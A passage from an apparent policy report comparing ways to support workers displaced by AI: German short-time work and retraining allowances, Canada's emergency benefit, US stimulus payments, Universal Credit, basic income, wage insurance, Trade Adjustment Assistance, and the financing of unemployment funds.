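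Germany also has a separate scheme for permanent job losses, called transfer short-time work. When a firm restructures, its redundant staff can move to a transfer company, which employs them for up to a year while they train and look for work, so they don't become unemployed right away. The Bundesregierung's *Stand der Planungen für eine Modernisierung der Arbeitslosenversicherung* (2026) reports that firms started 478 measures under the transfer rules in 2025, with places for about 39,000 people. This scheme suits a payroll department that AI has replaced much better than ordinary short-time work does, because it doesn't depend on the payroll jobs returning.

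### Slowing automation down

The best reply to the charge that paying employers preserves useless jobs is that the speed of job loss matters in itself. Suppose a city has 100 payroll clerks, and ten a year can move into other work. If every firm automates payroll in January, 90 clerks are still out of work at the end of the year, and the last of them waits a decade. If the firms automate ten posts a year, nobody waits. The firms save less money this way, but dismissing a clerk who has no other job to go to doesn't free her to produce anything else.

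Two economic models make this argument precise. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2023) assumes that people need time to change occupation, so a sudden shock lowers their incomes more than a gradual one. In this model, a government can improve welfare by taxing a new technology and then phasing the tax out. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2025) adds that displaced workers can't easily borrow while they change occupation. Firms ignore this hardship when they compare the cost of a machine with the wage, so as a group they automate too fast. In this model, slowing automation is worthwhile even for a government that doesn't care about inequality, and it still helps somewhat when social insurance is generous.

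Both models support slowing the loss of payroll clerks' jobs, but not preventing it forever. The delay helps only if clerks start moving to other work before their jobs end; otherwise it just postpones the problem. A government would also have to judge how much to slow AI, with little idea of how quickly the technology would improve.

Short-time work also differs from the policy these models support, because it pays for idle hours rather than raising the cost of the technology. If the agency didn't enforce the rule on temporary losses, a firm could install its AI system in January and have the state pay most of the cost of its idle clerks until December. The clerks' incomes would be safer, but automation would go just as fast, or faster because the firm would face less resistance from its staff.

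A retention tax credit comes closer. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, has proposed credits lasting several years for firms that adopt AI and move their workers into substantially different roles instead of dismissing them. The company says that if unemployment reached about 10 percent, it would support regulations and incentives that manage the pace of displacement, as long as they applied to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its customers to the others. The offer is notable because Anthropic sells the technology, although it would only take effect in a severe slump.

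The company concedes that such credits could prop up unproductive firms and invite fraud. They would also pay many employers for doing what they would have done anyway. A tax office would have to decide whether a clerk who now checks payslips produced by an AI system has a substantially different role. That is not much easier than deciding whether a clerk lost her job to AI.

### Paying for training inside the firm

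Workers need something to do with the hours they lose, and ordinary short-time work has a poor record of providing it. In the summer and autumn of 2020, when millions of Germans were on reduced hours, only 5 percent of them used the time for training.

In April 2024 Germany introduced the *Qualifizierungsgeld*, an allowance designed for structural change. It replaces part of a worker's pay while they train for a different job at the same firm. Unlike short-time work, it doesn't require the old work to come back. In principle it is almost exactly what the clerk needs, because her firm could retrain her for its purchasing department, for example, while the agency paid 60 percent of the wages she lost.

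By the end of 2025, about 350 people had used the allowance. In February 2026 alone, about 188,000 Germans registered as unemployed after losing or leaving a job covered by social insurance. The German government says it is too early, and the numbers are too small, to tell whether the allowance keeps people employed.

The conditions probably explain some of this. In a firm with fewer than 250 employees, at least a tenth of the staff must need new skills because of structural change, and the threshold is higher for larger firms. All but the smallest firms also need an agreement with their works council or a union. There may be a deeper difficulty that simpler forms wouldn't fix, because the employer has to know what it will want the person to do afterwards. A firm that has just automated its payroll may have no idea, or may already know that it wants fewer people.

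### People who have not been hired

All these schemes require an existing employment contract. Someone in a German mini-job has a contract but doesn't qualify for short-time work, because the job falls outside unemployment insurance. An employer can put a temporary worker on short-time work but is free to let the contract run out instead. Someone hired after a firm has begun to lose work qualifies only if there was a compelling reason to hire them or they have just finished an apprenticeship, according to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Merkblatt Kurzarbeitergeld (Merkblatt 8b)* (2026).

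Paying employers to keep workers doesn't help people who have yet to be hired. That could matter a great deal with AI, because the easiest way for a firm to shed jobs is to stop filling them. When a payroll clerk retires and the firm doesn't advertise the post, it has dismissed nobody and there are no lost hours to subsidise. Whoever would have got the job, often someone young, loses out. The subsidy may make this worse, since a firm with ten half-idle clerks is unlikely to hire an eleventh. A graduate who applies there gets neither a wage nor short-time pay, and without a record of contributions she can't claim unemployment insurance.

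## The case for cash that does not depend on a work record

A government could send cash directly to people whom neither unemployment insurance nor wage subsidies reach. Supporters think a fast, broad loss of jobs calls for payments that do not depend on a work record, partly because checking records is slow when millions of people apply at once.

Canadian officials faced these problems in March 2020. They saw from their statistics that millions of workers wouldn't qualify for Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment insurance, and they expected the usual checks on claims to take months, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Emergency Response Benefit* (2021). So they designed a flat emergency benefit for anyone who applied and met a few conditions. The United States used tax records to send payments to most adults automatically. Britain already had a minimum income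 benefit, Universal Credit, that people could claim online.

### Canada's emergency benefit

The Canada Emergency Response Benefit paid C$500 a week to people who had lost all or most of their work because of the pandemic. Because the amount was flat, nobody had to calculate each applicant's former earnings. It was close to the C$470 a week the average insurance claimant had been getting.

Applicants declared that they met the conditions and sent no documents. Before paying, the tax agency checked that they had a valid social insurance number, were alive and at least 15, and were not in a federal prison. It left most other checks until after payment. The Auditor General of Canada's *Specific COVID-19 Benefits* (2022) reports that the benefit reached 8.5 million people and cost C$74.8 billion.

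The Canada Emergency Response Benefit still had a small work test. Applicants needed at least C$5,000 of earnings in 2019 or the previous twelve months, so Canada had to create another benefit for students and recent graduates. Applicants also had to say that they had lost work because of the pandemic. It is hard to tell whether someone lost their job because of AI, so an AI version would work better if it asked only whether their earnings had stopped.

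At first, recipients could not earn anything. The government soon let them earn up to C$1,000 in each four-week period, but someone who expected to earn C$1,001 still lost the whole C$2,000 benefit.

### American stimulus payments

Most Americans didn't have to apply for their stimulus payments. The Internal Revenue Service used tax returns to decide who was eligible and sent the money to the bank account or home address it had on file, as News On 6's *10M People Are Still Eligible For Stimulus, But Clock Is Ticking* explains. Three rounds paid a single adult up to $1,200, $600 and $1,400. The full amount went to single people with incomes up to $75,000 and married couples with incomes up to $150,000. There was no minimum income, so people who had never worked could qualify.

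However, many of the poorest Americans don't have to file tax returns. *Stimulus Checks*, by the federal government's auditor, GAO, reports that in 2020 officials had to contact about 9 million people who had not filed but might be eligible for the payments.

Tax returns are also out of date. A single professional who earned $120,000 in 2019 and lost her job in April 2020 got nothing from the first round, because her last return showed her old salary. She had to wait until she filed her next return, in 2021, to claim the money. The payments were also too small to live on without other support. Someone who received all three got $3,200 over about a year, or $267 a month.

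### Universal Credit

Universal Credit is a permanent benefit for low-income households, whether or not anyone in them works. The Department for Work and Pensions starts with an allowance, adds help with costs such as rent and children, and deducts 55 pence for each pound of take-home pay, though some households can earn a certain amount before the deduction begins. A displaced accountant who finds two days' work a week therefore stays on the benefit and keeps 45 pence of each extra pound, which is much better than Canada's abrupt cut-off.

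Before paying Universal Credit, the Department for Work and Pensions assesses a household's costs and earnings over a month and verifies the claimant's identity during that time, according to the National Audit Office's *Universal Credit*. Claimants wait at least five weeks for their first payment. In the six months to February 2020, 57 percent of households making a new claim took a repayable advance (National Audit Office, 2020), which meant that many began their claim in debt to the department.

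The Independent reported that the number of claimants roughly doubled from three million at the start of the pandemic, and that the department relaxed its checks to pay them promptly. The government did not need to create a new benefit, but the online identity service could not keep up. According to Computer Weekly, tens of thousands of people were queuing online to prove their identity before the government let them use their existing tax logins.

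### Information needed to pay people

All of these programmes need a way to identify people. Canada used social insurance numbers and the United States used tax files. A payment to every adult would need the most complete register, because it would have to include people who don't deal with the tax office.

Income data matters less for a flat payment than for a means-tested one. Universal Credit can adjust to a fall in wages within a month because British employers report pay to the tax authority whenever they pay staff. Canada had no such system in 2020. An official review had recommended one in 2017, but five years later the tax agency was still planning to write a business case. With such a system, Canada could have checked much of what applicants declared and still paid them quickly.

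Finally, the office needs somewhere to send the money. The World Bank's *COVID-19 crisis showed future G2P payments should be digital* describes this as the second obstacle after registration in many countries, where millions of people opened their first account during the pandemic. Collecting account details in advance would be a cheap way for a government to prepare for an AI shock or any other emergency.

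A harder choice is whether to check claims before or after paying them. Checking first makes people wait, which harms them. Gelman, Orlando and Patki studied Americans whose unemployment benefits arrived late and found that their spending fell by about half of the income they had lost. When the delayed benefits came as a lump sum, people spent more of the money on big-ticket items, so it didn't simply make up for the groceries they had gone without.

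### Getting overpayments back

Checking eligibility after payment means asking some people to return money they have already spent. Canada's auditor found C$4.6 billion in overpayments to individuals and said at least another C$27.4 billion, much of it wage subsidies to employers, needed investigation.

The tax agency started sending recovery letters in 2023. It can keep people's tax refunds and take money from their wages. By November 2025, about 1.4 million people had repaid C$3.3 billion, and the agency was still owed C$10.35 billion (Morrison, 2025, *CRA says it's owed more than $10 billion in COVID-19 benefit payments*). By September 2026, the debt had fallen to C$5.56 billion (Cummings, 2026, *CRA still owed over $5B in COVID-19 benefits sent to ineligible recipients*). Most of that fall probably came from write-offs, which rose from C$26 million to C$4.5 billion in the government's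 last fiscal year (Lord, 2026, *Ottawa wrote off $4.5B in COVID benefit repayments last year*).

The write-off equals about 4 percent of what Canada's pandemic programmes for individuals paid out. Statistics Canada estimated that 11.6 percent of Canadians would have been poor in 2020 without government benefits. The actual rate was 6.4 percent. Four percent seems a fair price for that reduction, but the programmes also left some people in debt. About 560,000 recipients of the emergency benefit appeared to have earned less than the required C$5,000. They had received C$5.2 billion, or roughly C$9,200 each. Anyone in this group who was ineligible could owe nearly twice what they had earned in a year.

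Those suspected overpayments, the largest category in the emergency benefit, existed only because Canada had kept a work test, the C$5,000 rule. The American payments, which had very few conditions, had an improper payment rate of around 2 percent. Universal Credit had an overpayment rate of 9.4 percent in 2019–20, a year that fell almost entirely before the pandemic, even though the department checks claims before paying. Its amounts depend on earnings, savings and who lives in the home, all of which can change or be misreported.

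### The cost of paying everyone

Removing every condition from cash support produces a universal basic income, a regular payment to each adult whatever they earn or own. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, a large part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support, possibly through a basic income (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). Sam Altman of OpenAI no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone would be enough and wants people to own a share of what AI produces. *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said the question of a basic income deserves serious consideration.

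The difficulty with paying everyone is the cost. Suppose AI displaces 10 million Americans and the government pays each of them $1,000 a month. That costs $120 billion a year. Paying the same amount to all 260 million adults costs about $3.1 trillion, or roughly two fifths of current federal spending. That is 26 times as much, and each displaced person still gets $1,000 a month.

Supporters can reply that the government could tax the payment back from people who kept their jobs. Raising an employed person's taxes by $12,000 a year would cancel out the payment. The government could then use annual tax returns to target the money, without deciding in advance who had lost work. This is a good answer to the charge of waste, but Congress would have to pass a very large tax increase along with the payment, and it usually finds sending cheques easier than raising taxes.

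The evidence on stimulus payments also favours some targeting. American households spent 25 to 40 cents of each stimulus dollar within the first weeks, and those whose incomes had fallen further spent more, according to Chicago Booth's *How Effective Were Stimulus Checks in the US?*. But the payments greatly helped people who had lost income and received unemployment insurance late or not at all, as Gelman and Stephens (2022) point out in *Lessons Learned from Economic Impact Payments during COVID-19*, a chapter of *Recession Remedies*. The payments were poorly targeted partly because reaching these people required paying broadly.

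A benefit that people apply for, like Canada's, could reach many of the same people for far less money. If it also paid one person who had lost nothing for every displaced American who applied, it would cost $240 billion a year. That many wrongful payments would be a scandal, but the total would still be less than a tenth of the cost of paying everyone. Such a benefit seems a better choice than a basic income if only a minority of jobs disappear. The argument weakens as more people lose their work, because a benefit for the displaced would then go to most adults.

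### Effects on work

Flat payments can make low-paid work unattractive. More than a third of applicants for Canada's benefit had earned less than C$500 a week, so the benefit paid them more than their jobs had. Only 11 percent of people who had earned about that much went back to work between April and May 2020. The auditor concluded that the benefit discouraged work, and it probably did. But many workplaces were still closed that spring, so the figure doesn't show how many people stayed home because of the money.

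A smaller, permanent payment might do less harm. OpenResearch, which Altman helped to fund, ran an American trial in which people who got $1,000 a month for three years worked only one or two hours a week less than a comparison group. But the participants knew the money would stop, and most could still find jobs.

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood recommend a basic income for an economy in which AI has replaced nearly all human labour. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, objects that their model includes no other way of redistributing money. He prefers negative tax rates, under which the state tops up earnings, including for meaningful activities that pay little or nothing today. This would encourage people to stay active. But the state would have to decide which activities count, and a displaced clerk who could not find one would need other income in the meantime.

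### A professional's mortgage

Low payments are a bigger problem for many of the office workers whom AI might displace. For a single professional who earned $10,000 a month, a $1,000 monthly payment would replace a tenth of her salary and cover a third of her $3,000 mortgage payment. A flat payment that replaced half her salary would have to be $5,000 a month, far more than a displaced cashier had ever earned. Paying that to 10 million people would cost $600 billion a year, and paying it to all adults would cost $15.6 trillion, about half of the American economy.

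Unemployment insurance avoids this because benefits rise with earlier wages, up to a cap. But flat cash can be worth more than weak insurance. The office administrator's insurance in Alabama would stop after $3,850, and a flat $1,000 a month would exceed that total in its fourth month. A sensible response to the objection is therefore to pay flat cash as a floor, with insurance on top for people who have earned it.

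Neither would necessarily save the professional's house. In 2020 many British and Canadian lenders let borrowers postpone their mortgage payments. Postponement works well for someone who will soon have her salary back, but someone whose occupation has disappeared may do better to sell, and the cash gives her some time to do it without panic.

### Savings and partners

Universal Credit's basic allowance for a single adult is a little over £400 a month, and many displaced professionals wouldn't get even that. Anyone with more than £16,000 in savings is excluded, and severance pay can push a household over the limit. Couples have to claim together, and if they have no children and no rent to pay, one partner's take-home pay of around £1,200 a month reduces the benefit to nothing. A full-time job at the minimum wage pays more than that. Universal Credit's housing support doesn't cover mortgages,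 though homeowners can get a government loan towards the interest after three months.

These rules have a reasonable purpose, since a household with £80,000 in the bank can manage without help for a while, and taxpayers with no savings might resent supporting it. But couples who both work plan their mortgages around two salaries, and a rule that treats one modest salary as enough for both partners may force them to sell their home soon after the other stops.

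A government can relax the means test in an emergency without creating a new benefit. Germany did so in March 2020, when it largely stopped counting savings for new claims to its minimum income benefit, though it still counted a partner's earnings. Suspending the savings test for six months makes sense if people are likely to be back at work by then. If the jobs are not coming back, the government has to decide how much of their savings people should spend before they get help.

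## The case for a separate insurance against job loss from AI

Unemployment insurance replaces part of the pay a displaced worker misses while she looks for work, but it doesn't cover a lower wage in her next job, which can cost her far more. Suppose the American office administrator on $5,000 a month spends six months unemployed and then takes a job at $4,000, because AI now does most of what she was good at. She loses $30,000, before benefits, while she is unemployed, and another $180,000 if she works for fifteen years at the lower wage.

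Supporters of a separate insurance expect AI to cause many losses of the second kind. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) argues that people whose whole line of work is obsolete can't wait for similar jobs to come back, so they need much more retraining and financial support than existing programmes offer. *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), by the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, offers some historical support. It found that the automation of American telephone exchanges hurt women who already worked as operators, but not later cohorts, who had never learned the trade.

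### What the new schemes would pay

The AI Frontiers proposal would make both employees and freelancers contribute. It would pay more, or for longer, to people unlikely to find work soon, and charge firms more if they used a lot of AI. Somebody would have to measure each firm's AI use, and the article concedes that the charge could discourage small businesses from adopting AI. Recipients who earned more than $400,000 a year within five years would pay back some of the money. Few displaced administrators will earn that much, so the repayments would raise very little.

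The economist Robert Litan has worked on insurance for displaced workers for a quarter of a century. In 2001 he and Lori Kletzer proposed that the government cover half of the pay displaced workers lost by taking a lower-paying job, up to $10,000 a year, for up to two years after the layoff. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, which the Brookings Institution published in October 2026, estimates the cost of a new plan to protect workers from disruption by AI.

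In *Resilient by Design* (2025), Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania, who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, proposed two programmes so that policy wouldn't rely on one forecast. AI Adjustment Insurance is for a future in which many people have to change jobs but other jobs are available. It would give workers who lose their jobs to AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone takes a lower-paid job. The Digital Dividend is for a future in which many jobs never return. It would start as a small cash payment to everyone, which the government could raise if work became permanently scarce.

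In an interview on Empiricrafting, Marinescu said she would set this up now, because legislation is slow and help might otherwise come too late. She would pay for the dividend with a sales tax on the whole digital sector, since firms could more easily avoid a tax on AI alone. The dividend would also fill a gap in the American system, where even food stamps generally require able-bodied adults to have a job or look for one. But even $100 a month for every adult would cost about $312 billion a year.

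The Transition Wages in Ron Wyden's Senate bill are narrower, since they would go only to people who lost their jobs to technological change and were retraining. Blake reports that recipients could get up to 26 additional weeks of support, and mentions that Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, reported income support lasting up to two years. The bill would also test help with tuition.

### Topping up a lower wage

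Wage insurance is the most original part of these plans, because it pays people after they have gone back to work. The administrator's new job pays $4,000 a month, $1,000 less than her old one. If the insurance covers half the gap, she gets another $500, which brings her monthly income to $4,500 before tax.

The insurance changes which jobs are worth taking. Suppose she could hold out for a job at $4,600 a month. Without the insurance, settling for $4,000 would cost her $600 a month. With it, she would receive $4,500 in total from the lower-paid job and $4,800 from the better one, so settling would cost her only $300. The insurance therefore gives her less reason to wait, whereas longer unemployment benefits would give her more.

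The United States has tried wage insurance through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lost their jobs to imports. It paid workers over 50 who took a lower-paid job half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. An administrator whose pay fell by $1,000 a month would reach that limit after twenty months.

In a study reported in Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit for wage insurance, who were otherwise much the same. The insurance raised the probability of having a job by 8 to 17 percent in the two years after the layoff, though this effect later faded to zero. It raised total earnings over four years by $18,000. The government got back more than it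 spent, because people returned to work and paid taxes sooner.

Other countries had less success. In a randomised trial in the 1990s, Canada offered displaced workers 75 percent of the gap between their old and new pay for up to two years if they found a full-time job within six months. The offer slightly raised the share who did, but it hardly reduced spending on unemployment benefits. From 2003 Germany paid unemployed people aged 50 and over half of the difference in net pay when they took a lower-paid job. Few used the scheme, evaluators found no clear effect on employment, and the government closed it to new claimants after 2011. One possible reason is that older Germans could draw unemployment insurance for longer than Americans, so they were under less pressure to accept a badly paid job.

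The American result might also be smaller if millions of people had wage insurance at once. Marinescu acknowledges that recipients would compete for the same jobs, and that help with job search stops working when everyone in a local labour market gets it. Wage insurance therefore suits a period when employers are still hiring. Anthropic's policy framework recommends it for a milder unemployment scenario, according to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*.

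Even where it works, wage insurance covers only a small part of the value of lost skills. The administrator would get $10,000 towards a loss of $180,000. A lawyer whose pay fell from $120,000 a year to $72,000 would have got nothing from the American scheme, because it excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000. Supporters of a separate insurance are right that such losses can be very large, but the schemes they propose mostly help people through the first two years.

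### The record of Trade Adjustment Assistance

Administrators of a separate insurance also have to determine who lost a job to AI. Trade Adjustment Assistance required a similar decision about imports for sixty years. A group of workers, their union or their employer filed a petition with the Department of Labor, and an investigator decided whether the group had lost their jobs because of trade. If the investigator found that they had, each worker could apply for benefits.

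Congress created the programme in 1962. In the first six years workers filed 26 petitions, and officials approved none. In 1974 Congress loosened the eligibility test and gave officials 60 days to decide. By 1980 they were approving 81 percent of applications, and nearly 700,000 workers qualified that year. The Reagan administration then became stricter, and the approval rate fell below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982, although people were still losing jobs to imports. So few people applied afterwards that one expert suspected many thought the programme no longer existed.

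Trade Adjustment Assistance was always far too small for the number of jobs lost to trade. Economists estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in the United States in the early and mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Even workers who qualified often waited months or years after their layoff for help.

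Marinescu blames Congress's cap on spending. Equitable Growth puts more weight on the fear of helping the wrong people, which led officials to work harder at keeping some workers out than at getting others in. Both probably mattered, but a bigger budget would not have made it easier to prove why a worker was laid off.

Refusals also lost the incumbent party votes. Yotam Margalit's study of the 2004 election found that voters punished the party more for job losses caused by foreign competition than for other job losses, and that this effect was stronger where officials had rejected a larger share of the workers who applied for help.

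The programme lapsed in 2022, when Congress failed to renew it, and now serves only workers it had already approved. Any separate scheme could lapse in the same way, because people who have just lost their jobs to one particular cause are a small group and badly placed to organise. Unemployment insurance has many defenders because it covers most employees.

### Results for the workers who got in

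Researchers disagree about how much the training helped. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica compared participants with other unemployed workers. After four years the participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings, but had lost so much pay while training that they were worse off overall. Mathematica put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. It also warned that four years might be too short to see the full benefit and that the Great Recession could have distorted the results.

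Hyman reached a much more favourable conclusion using twenty years of census data. Some investigators approved petitions far more readily than others, so he could compare workers whose cases happened to go to lenient investigators with those whose cases went to strict ones. Workers lost about $10,000 in income while enrolled in retraining, but it raised their earnings by $50,000 over ten years. The gains faded in states where the training was short.

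Hyman's study is the more convincing of the two because it follows people for longer and better accounts for differences between people who sign up for training and those who don't. But it doesn't show that officials chose the right courses. Meyers and Besanko note in *Adjusting to Automation* that only 37 percent of trainees found work in the occupation they had trained for.

His method works only because investigators differed so much in how they judged petitions from the same industry. Whether a worker was certified for help therefore depended partly on which investigator handled the petition.

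### Proving that AI was the cause

Investigators of trade cases could at least look up imports of steel or shirts. A firm that buys AI software may use it to replace its payroll clerks or to help them, or may hardly use it. Managers themselves may not know which job losses AI caused if they cut staff for several reasons at once.

Companies may have reasons to misreport whether AI caused a layoff. One of Marinescu's interviewers cited Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company that attributed layoffs to AI when a skeptic might have blamed its falling share price. Under the AI Frontiers plan, which charges firms for using AI, a company would be tempted to deny that AI contributed to its layoffs.

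Marinescu accepts that officials would wrongly approve some claims and wrongly reject others, but thinks they could be reasonably accurate. They might approve a claim if the worker's occupation was highly exposed to AI and the firm had recently invested in it. That would be quick to check, but soon nearly every office will have bought some AI, and the investment condition will then exclude almost nobody. It would still exclude a clerk whose firm never used AI and went out of business because its competitors did. A freelance translator whose clients stop calling has no employer whose AI investment officials could check.

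### Eligibility without proof

Equitable Growth proposes to avoid much of this by naming occupations at high risk and treating anyone who loses a job in them as eligible. A claims officer would then need to know only the person's occupation. Workers in those occupations could also get help changing careers before a layoff, when training costs them least because they still earn a wage.

The difficulty is choosing which occupations to cover. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) counts 37.1 million American workers in highly exposed jobs. About 26.5 million of them are in occupations whose members are generally well placed to find other work. Another 6.1 million, mainly in clerical and administrative jobs, are poorly placed to do so because they have little saved, are older, have narrow skills or live where there are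 few other jobs. Women make up 86 percent of this group. A list of all highly exposed occupations would cover about six times as many people as the group that most needs help. Still, covering too many occupations would be a smaller mistake than leaving out one that AI then wiped out, since workers on the list would receive money only if they lost their jobs.

Length of service is a simpler test. Kletzer and Litan's 2001 plan would have covered full-time workers who had spent at least two years in the job they lost, whatever the reason for the layoff. People who have done the same work for a long time usually have the most skill to lose, and payroll records show how long they did it. But the test disadvantages young people, who may have trained for years for an occupation that disappears soon after they enter it.

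Dropping the requirement to prove that AI caused a job loss need not cost much in ordinary times. Suppose a million long-serving American workers lose their jobs in a year, which is roughly normal, and each draws $10,000 in wage insurance. The total would be $10 billion, about a twelfth of the cost of paying 10 million displaced people $1,000 a month for a year. The cost would rise steeply if AI displaced many more workers, but the insurance is meant to cover them.

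Covering all workers who lose their jobs, whatever the cause, would also be fairer. Equitable Growth calls it perverse to give someone who loses a well-paid job to AI far more than a low-paid worker laid off for another reason. The Searchlight Institute makes the same case against OpenAI's suggestion of temporary help for particular industries in *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*, and wants Congress to expand programmes that serve all workers. With that change, however, the separate insurance against AI would largely become better unemployment insurance with wage insurance added.

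### Whether officials could decide in time

A scheme that requires proof wouldn't have to pay immediately, because ordinary unemployment insurance pays first. Officials would have to decide each claim before those benefits ran out, which means within 26 weeks in most states and 14 in Alabama. The 60-day limit from 1974 would be short enough, but nobody has shown that officials could meet it for AI claims, especially when claims multiply.

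New York has begun to collect some of the information needed to run such an insurance. Since March 2025, according to Print & Promo Marketing's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Transparency on AI-Driven Job Losses*, employers with at least 50 staff have had to disclose whether automation contributed to a mass layoff, 90 days before it happens. If employers answer honestly, a state could determine the cause of a layoff before anyone stops work. Researchers could check the disclosures against the firms' software purchases and later hiring. The disclosures would still not cover small layoffs or jobs that a firm never refills.

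A state could also run a trial at little cost. It would give the same claims to two officials working separately, and record how often they agreed, how long they took and how many refusals were overturned on appeal. It would then repeat this with ten times as many claims. If the officials agreed on most claims and workers had their money within 14 weeks, the main objection to cause-based insurance would be much weaker. The trial should include a group whom the state pays by length of service alone, to see whether requiring proof that AI caused the job loss saves enough money to justify the wait.

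## The case that welfare states financed from wages would run short of money

Every scheme described so far would cost more as people lost their jobs, and much of the money comes from people who are still working. German workers and employers together pay 2.6 percent of gross wages, up to a ceiling, for unemployment insurance, and American employers pay payroll taxes. A large loss of jobs to AI could drain these systems just when people needed them.

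The argument is that when people lose their jobs, spending on benefits rises and revenue falls, because the same people stop paying contributions. In a recession both effects reverse once firms start hiring again, but after a structural job loss they don't, so the gap between spending and revenue persists.

*When Stabilizers Destabilize*, a 2026 study of Germany, calls this "stabilizer inversion" because rules that steady the economy in a recession would destabilize public finances after a permanent shock. It assumes that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work, replaces 10, 50 or 70 percent of white-collar work, and estimates the costs under Germany's existing rules. Even in its conservative estimates, unemployment spending would double from its current level, and in its moderate scenarios the costs would exceed 60 percent of the federal budget.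 The study does not predict when AI might replace these shares of work.

The cost of supporting the payroll clerk in Bremen provides a rough check on this result. The employment agency pays her €1,440 a month in benefit and about €1,150 towards her pension, health and care insurance, or around €31,000 a year in total. Sixty percent of this year's federal budget is €315 billion, enough to support about 10 million people like her, more than a fifth of everyone working in Germany. The result is therefore believable if one accepts job losses on that scale. The sum is about 7 percent of German GDP, which is a lot of money, but a rich country could raise it.

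### How many claimants a fund can support

Suppose everyone earns the same wage. A share u of insured workers is unemployed and receives a fraction r of that wage, and everyone else pays a fraction c. The fund balances when contributions equal benefits:

c × (1 − u) = r × u, which gives u = c ÷ (c + r)

With a contribution rate of 2.6 percent and a replacement rate of 60 percent, 23 contributors are needed to fund each claimant, so the fund balances when about 4.2 percent of insured workers are drawing benefits.

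If that share doubles to 8.3 percent, benefits cost 5.0 percent of what the whole workforce would earn at full employment, while contributions bring in 2.4 percent. At Germany's present wages, the 2.6 percent deficit would be roughly €42 billion a year, about as much as the agency now collects in contributions.

Nearly all of this deficit comes from the first premise. Benefit spending doubles, but contributions fall by only 4 percent, because more than nine tenths of workers still pay in. The second premise is true, but it has little effect on an unemployment fund until a very large share of jobs has been lost.

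The actual German figures are less favourable than the simple example. The contribution rate is still 2.6 percent, but workers pay it on gross wages, while the benefit is 60 percent of net pay. The clerk's €1,440 is 40 percent of her gross wage of €3,600. The agency also pays her insurance contributions, which brings the total to 72 percent of her gross wage and lowers the break-even share to 3.5 percent.

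The agency also has to pay for training, short-time work and its own staff. After other income, these tasks take almost €20 billion of the €42.4 billion it expects from contributions in 2027. That leaves about 1.4 percent of wages for unemployment benefits, enough to support 1.9 percent of insured workers. (This is not comparable with the official unemployment rate, since many unemployed Germans receive the minimum income benefit instead.)

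A government can raise the contribution rate. Until 2006 Germany charged 6.5 percent, which in the simple example would cover an unemployment rate of almost 10 percent. But the required contribution rate rises faster than unemployment, because fewer workers have to support more claimants. At a 60 percent replacement rate, a fund with 20 percent of its members out of work needs contributions of 15 percent of wages. If half are out of work, each worker has to support one claimant, and the fund needs 60 percent. Contributions that high would give employers another reason to replace people with software.

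### What happens after twelve months

The third premise is only partly right about unemployment insurance, because the benefit is temporary. If a million people lose their jobs for good this year, most of them will stop drawing insurance within a year or two, whether or not they have found work. The fund's spending then falls, and only the small loss of contributions remains.

The speed of job losses therefore matters a great deal. If 10 million Germans like the clerk lost their jobs in one year, insuring them would cost about €310 billion. If those losses were spread evenly over ten years, the agency would have about a million additional claimants at any time, at a cost of €31 billion a year.

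The fund would be solvent again because the cost would fall on others. Some people would move to the tax-financed minimum income benefit, but if Dolls and Lay's simulation is right, most would have to live on savings or a partner's wage. If a government made insurance benefits last longer to protect them, as several reformers want, the fund would have to pay again.

The argument is much stronger for a whole welfare state than for its unemployment fund. While the clerk works, €1,200 of her monthly pay goes to tax and social contributions, and her employer pays roughly another €760. When she loses her job, the public sector loses nearly €2,000 a month in revenue and pays her €1,440. The agency's payments to her pension and health insurers cancel out, since one public fund is paying another. More than half of the combined cost is lost revenue, which continues after her unemployment insurance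 runs out.

### Germany's present deficits

Germany's unemployment fund is already short of money, even without a wave of AI job losses. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit plans to spend €58.8 billion in 2027 and to borrow €8.2 billion from the federal government. By the end of that year it could owe €18.7 billion. It expects to spend €30.8 billion on unemployment benefit, over 80 percent more than five years earlier, although the number of unemployed people has risen by only 24 percent since 2022. Higher wages account for some of that difference. Another likely reason is that people recently dismissed from steady jobs usually qualify for insurance, while many of the long-term unemployed don't.

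The usual reply is that an unemployment fund is meant to run deficits in bad times, because it could not help stabilise the economy if it cut benefits whenever claims rose. The Bundesbank takes this view in its *Public finances Monthly Report* (2026), which describes spending by Germany's employment agency as "breathing" with the economic cycle. The agency also blames its deficit mainly on a weak economy.

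That is probably right, but the expected date of the recovery keeps slipping. In May 2025 the agency forecast a shortfall of €11.9 billion by 2029, according to Allwork.Space's *Soaring Unemployment To Push German Labor Office Into 12 Billion-Euro Shortfall* (2025). This August it forecast a cumulative €23.4 billion by 2030, with a deficit of €5.2 billion in 2027, according to the Bundestag's *Steigendes Defizit bei der Bundesagentur für Arbeit* (2026). By November the forecast for 2027 had risen to €8.2 billion. A series of disappointing years would look much the same in the accounts whether a long slump or a permanent loss of jobs caused it.

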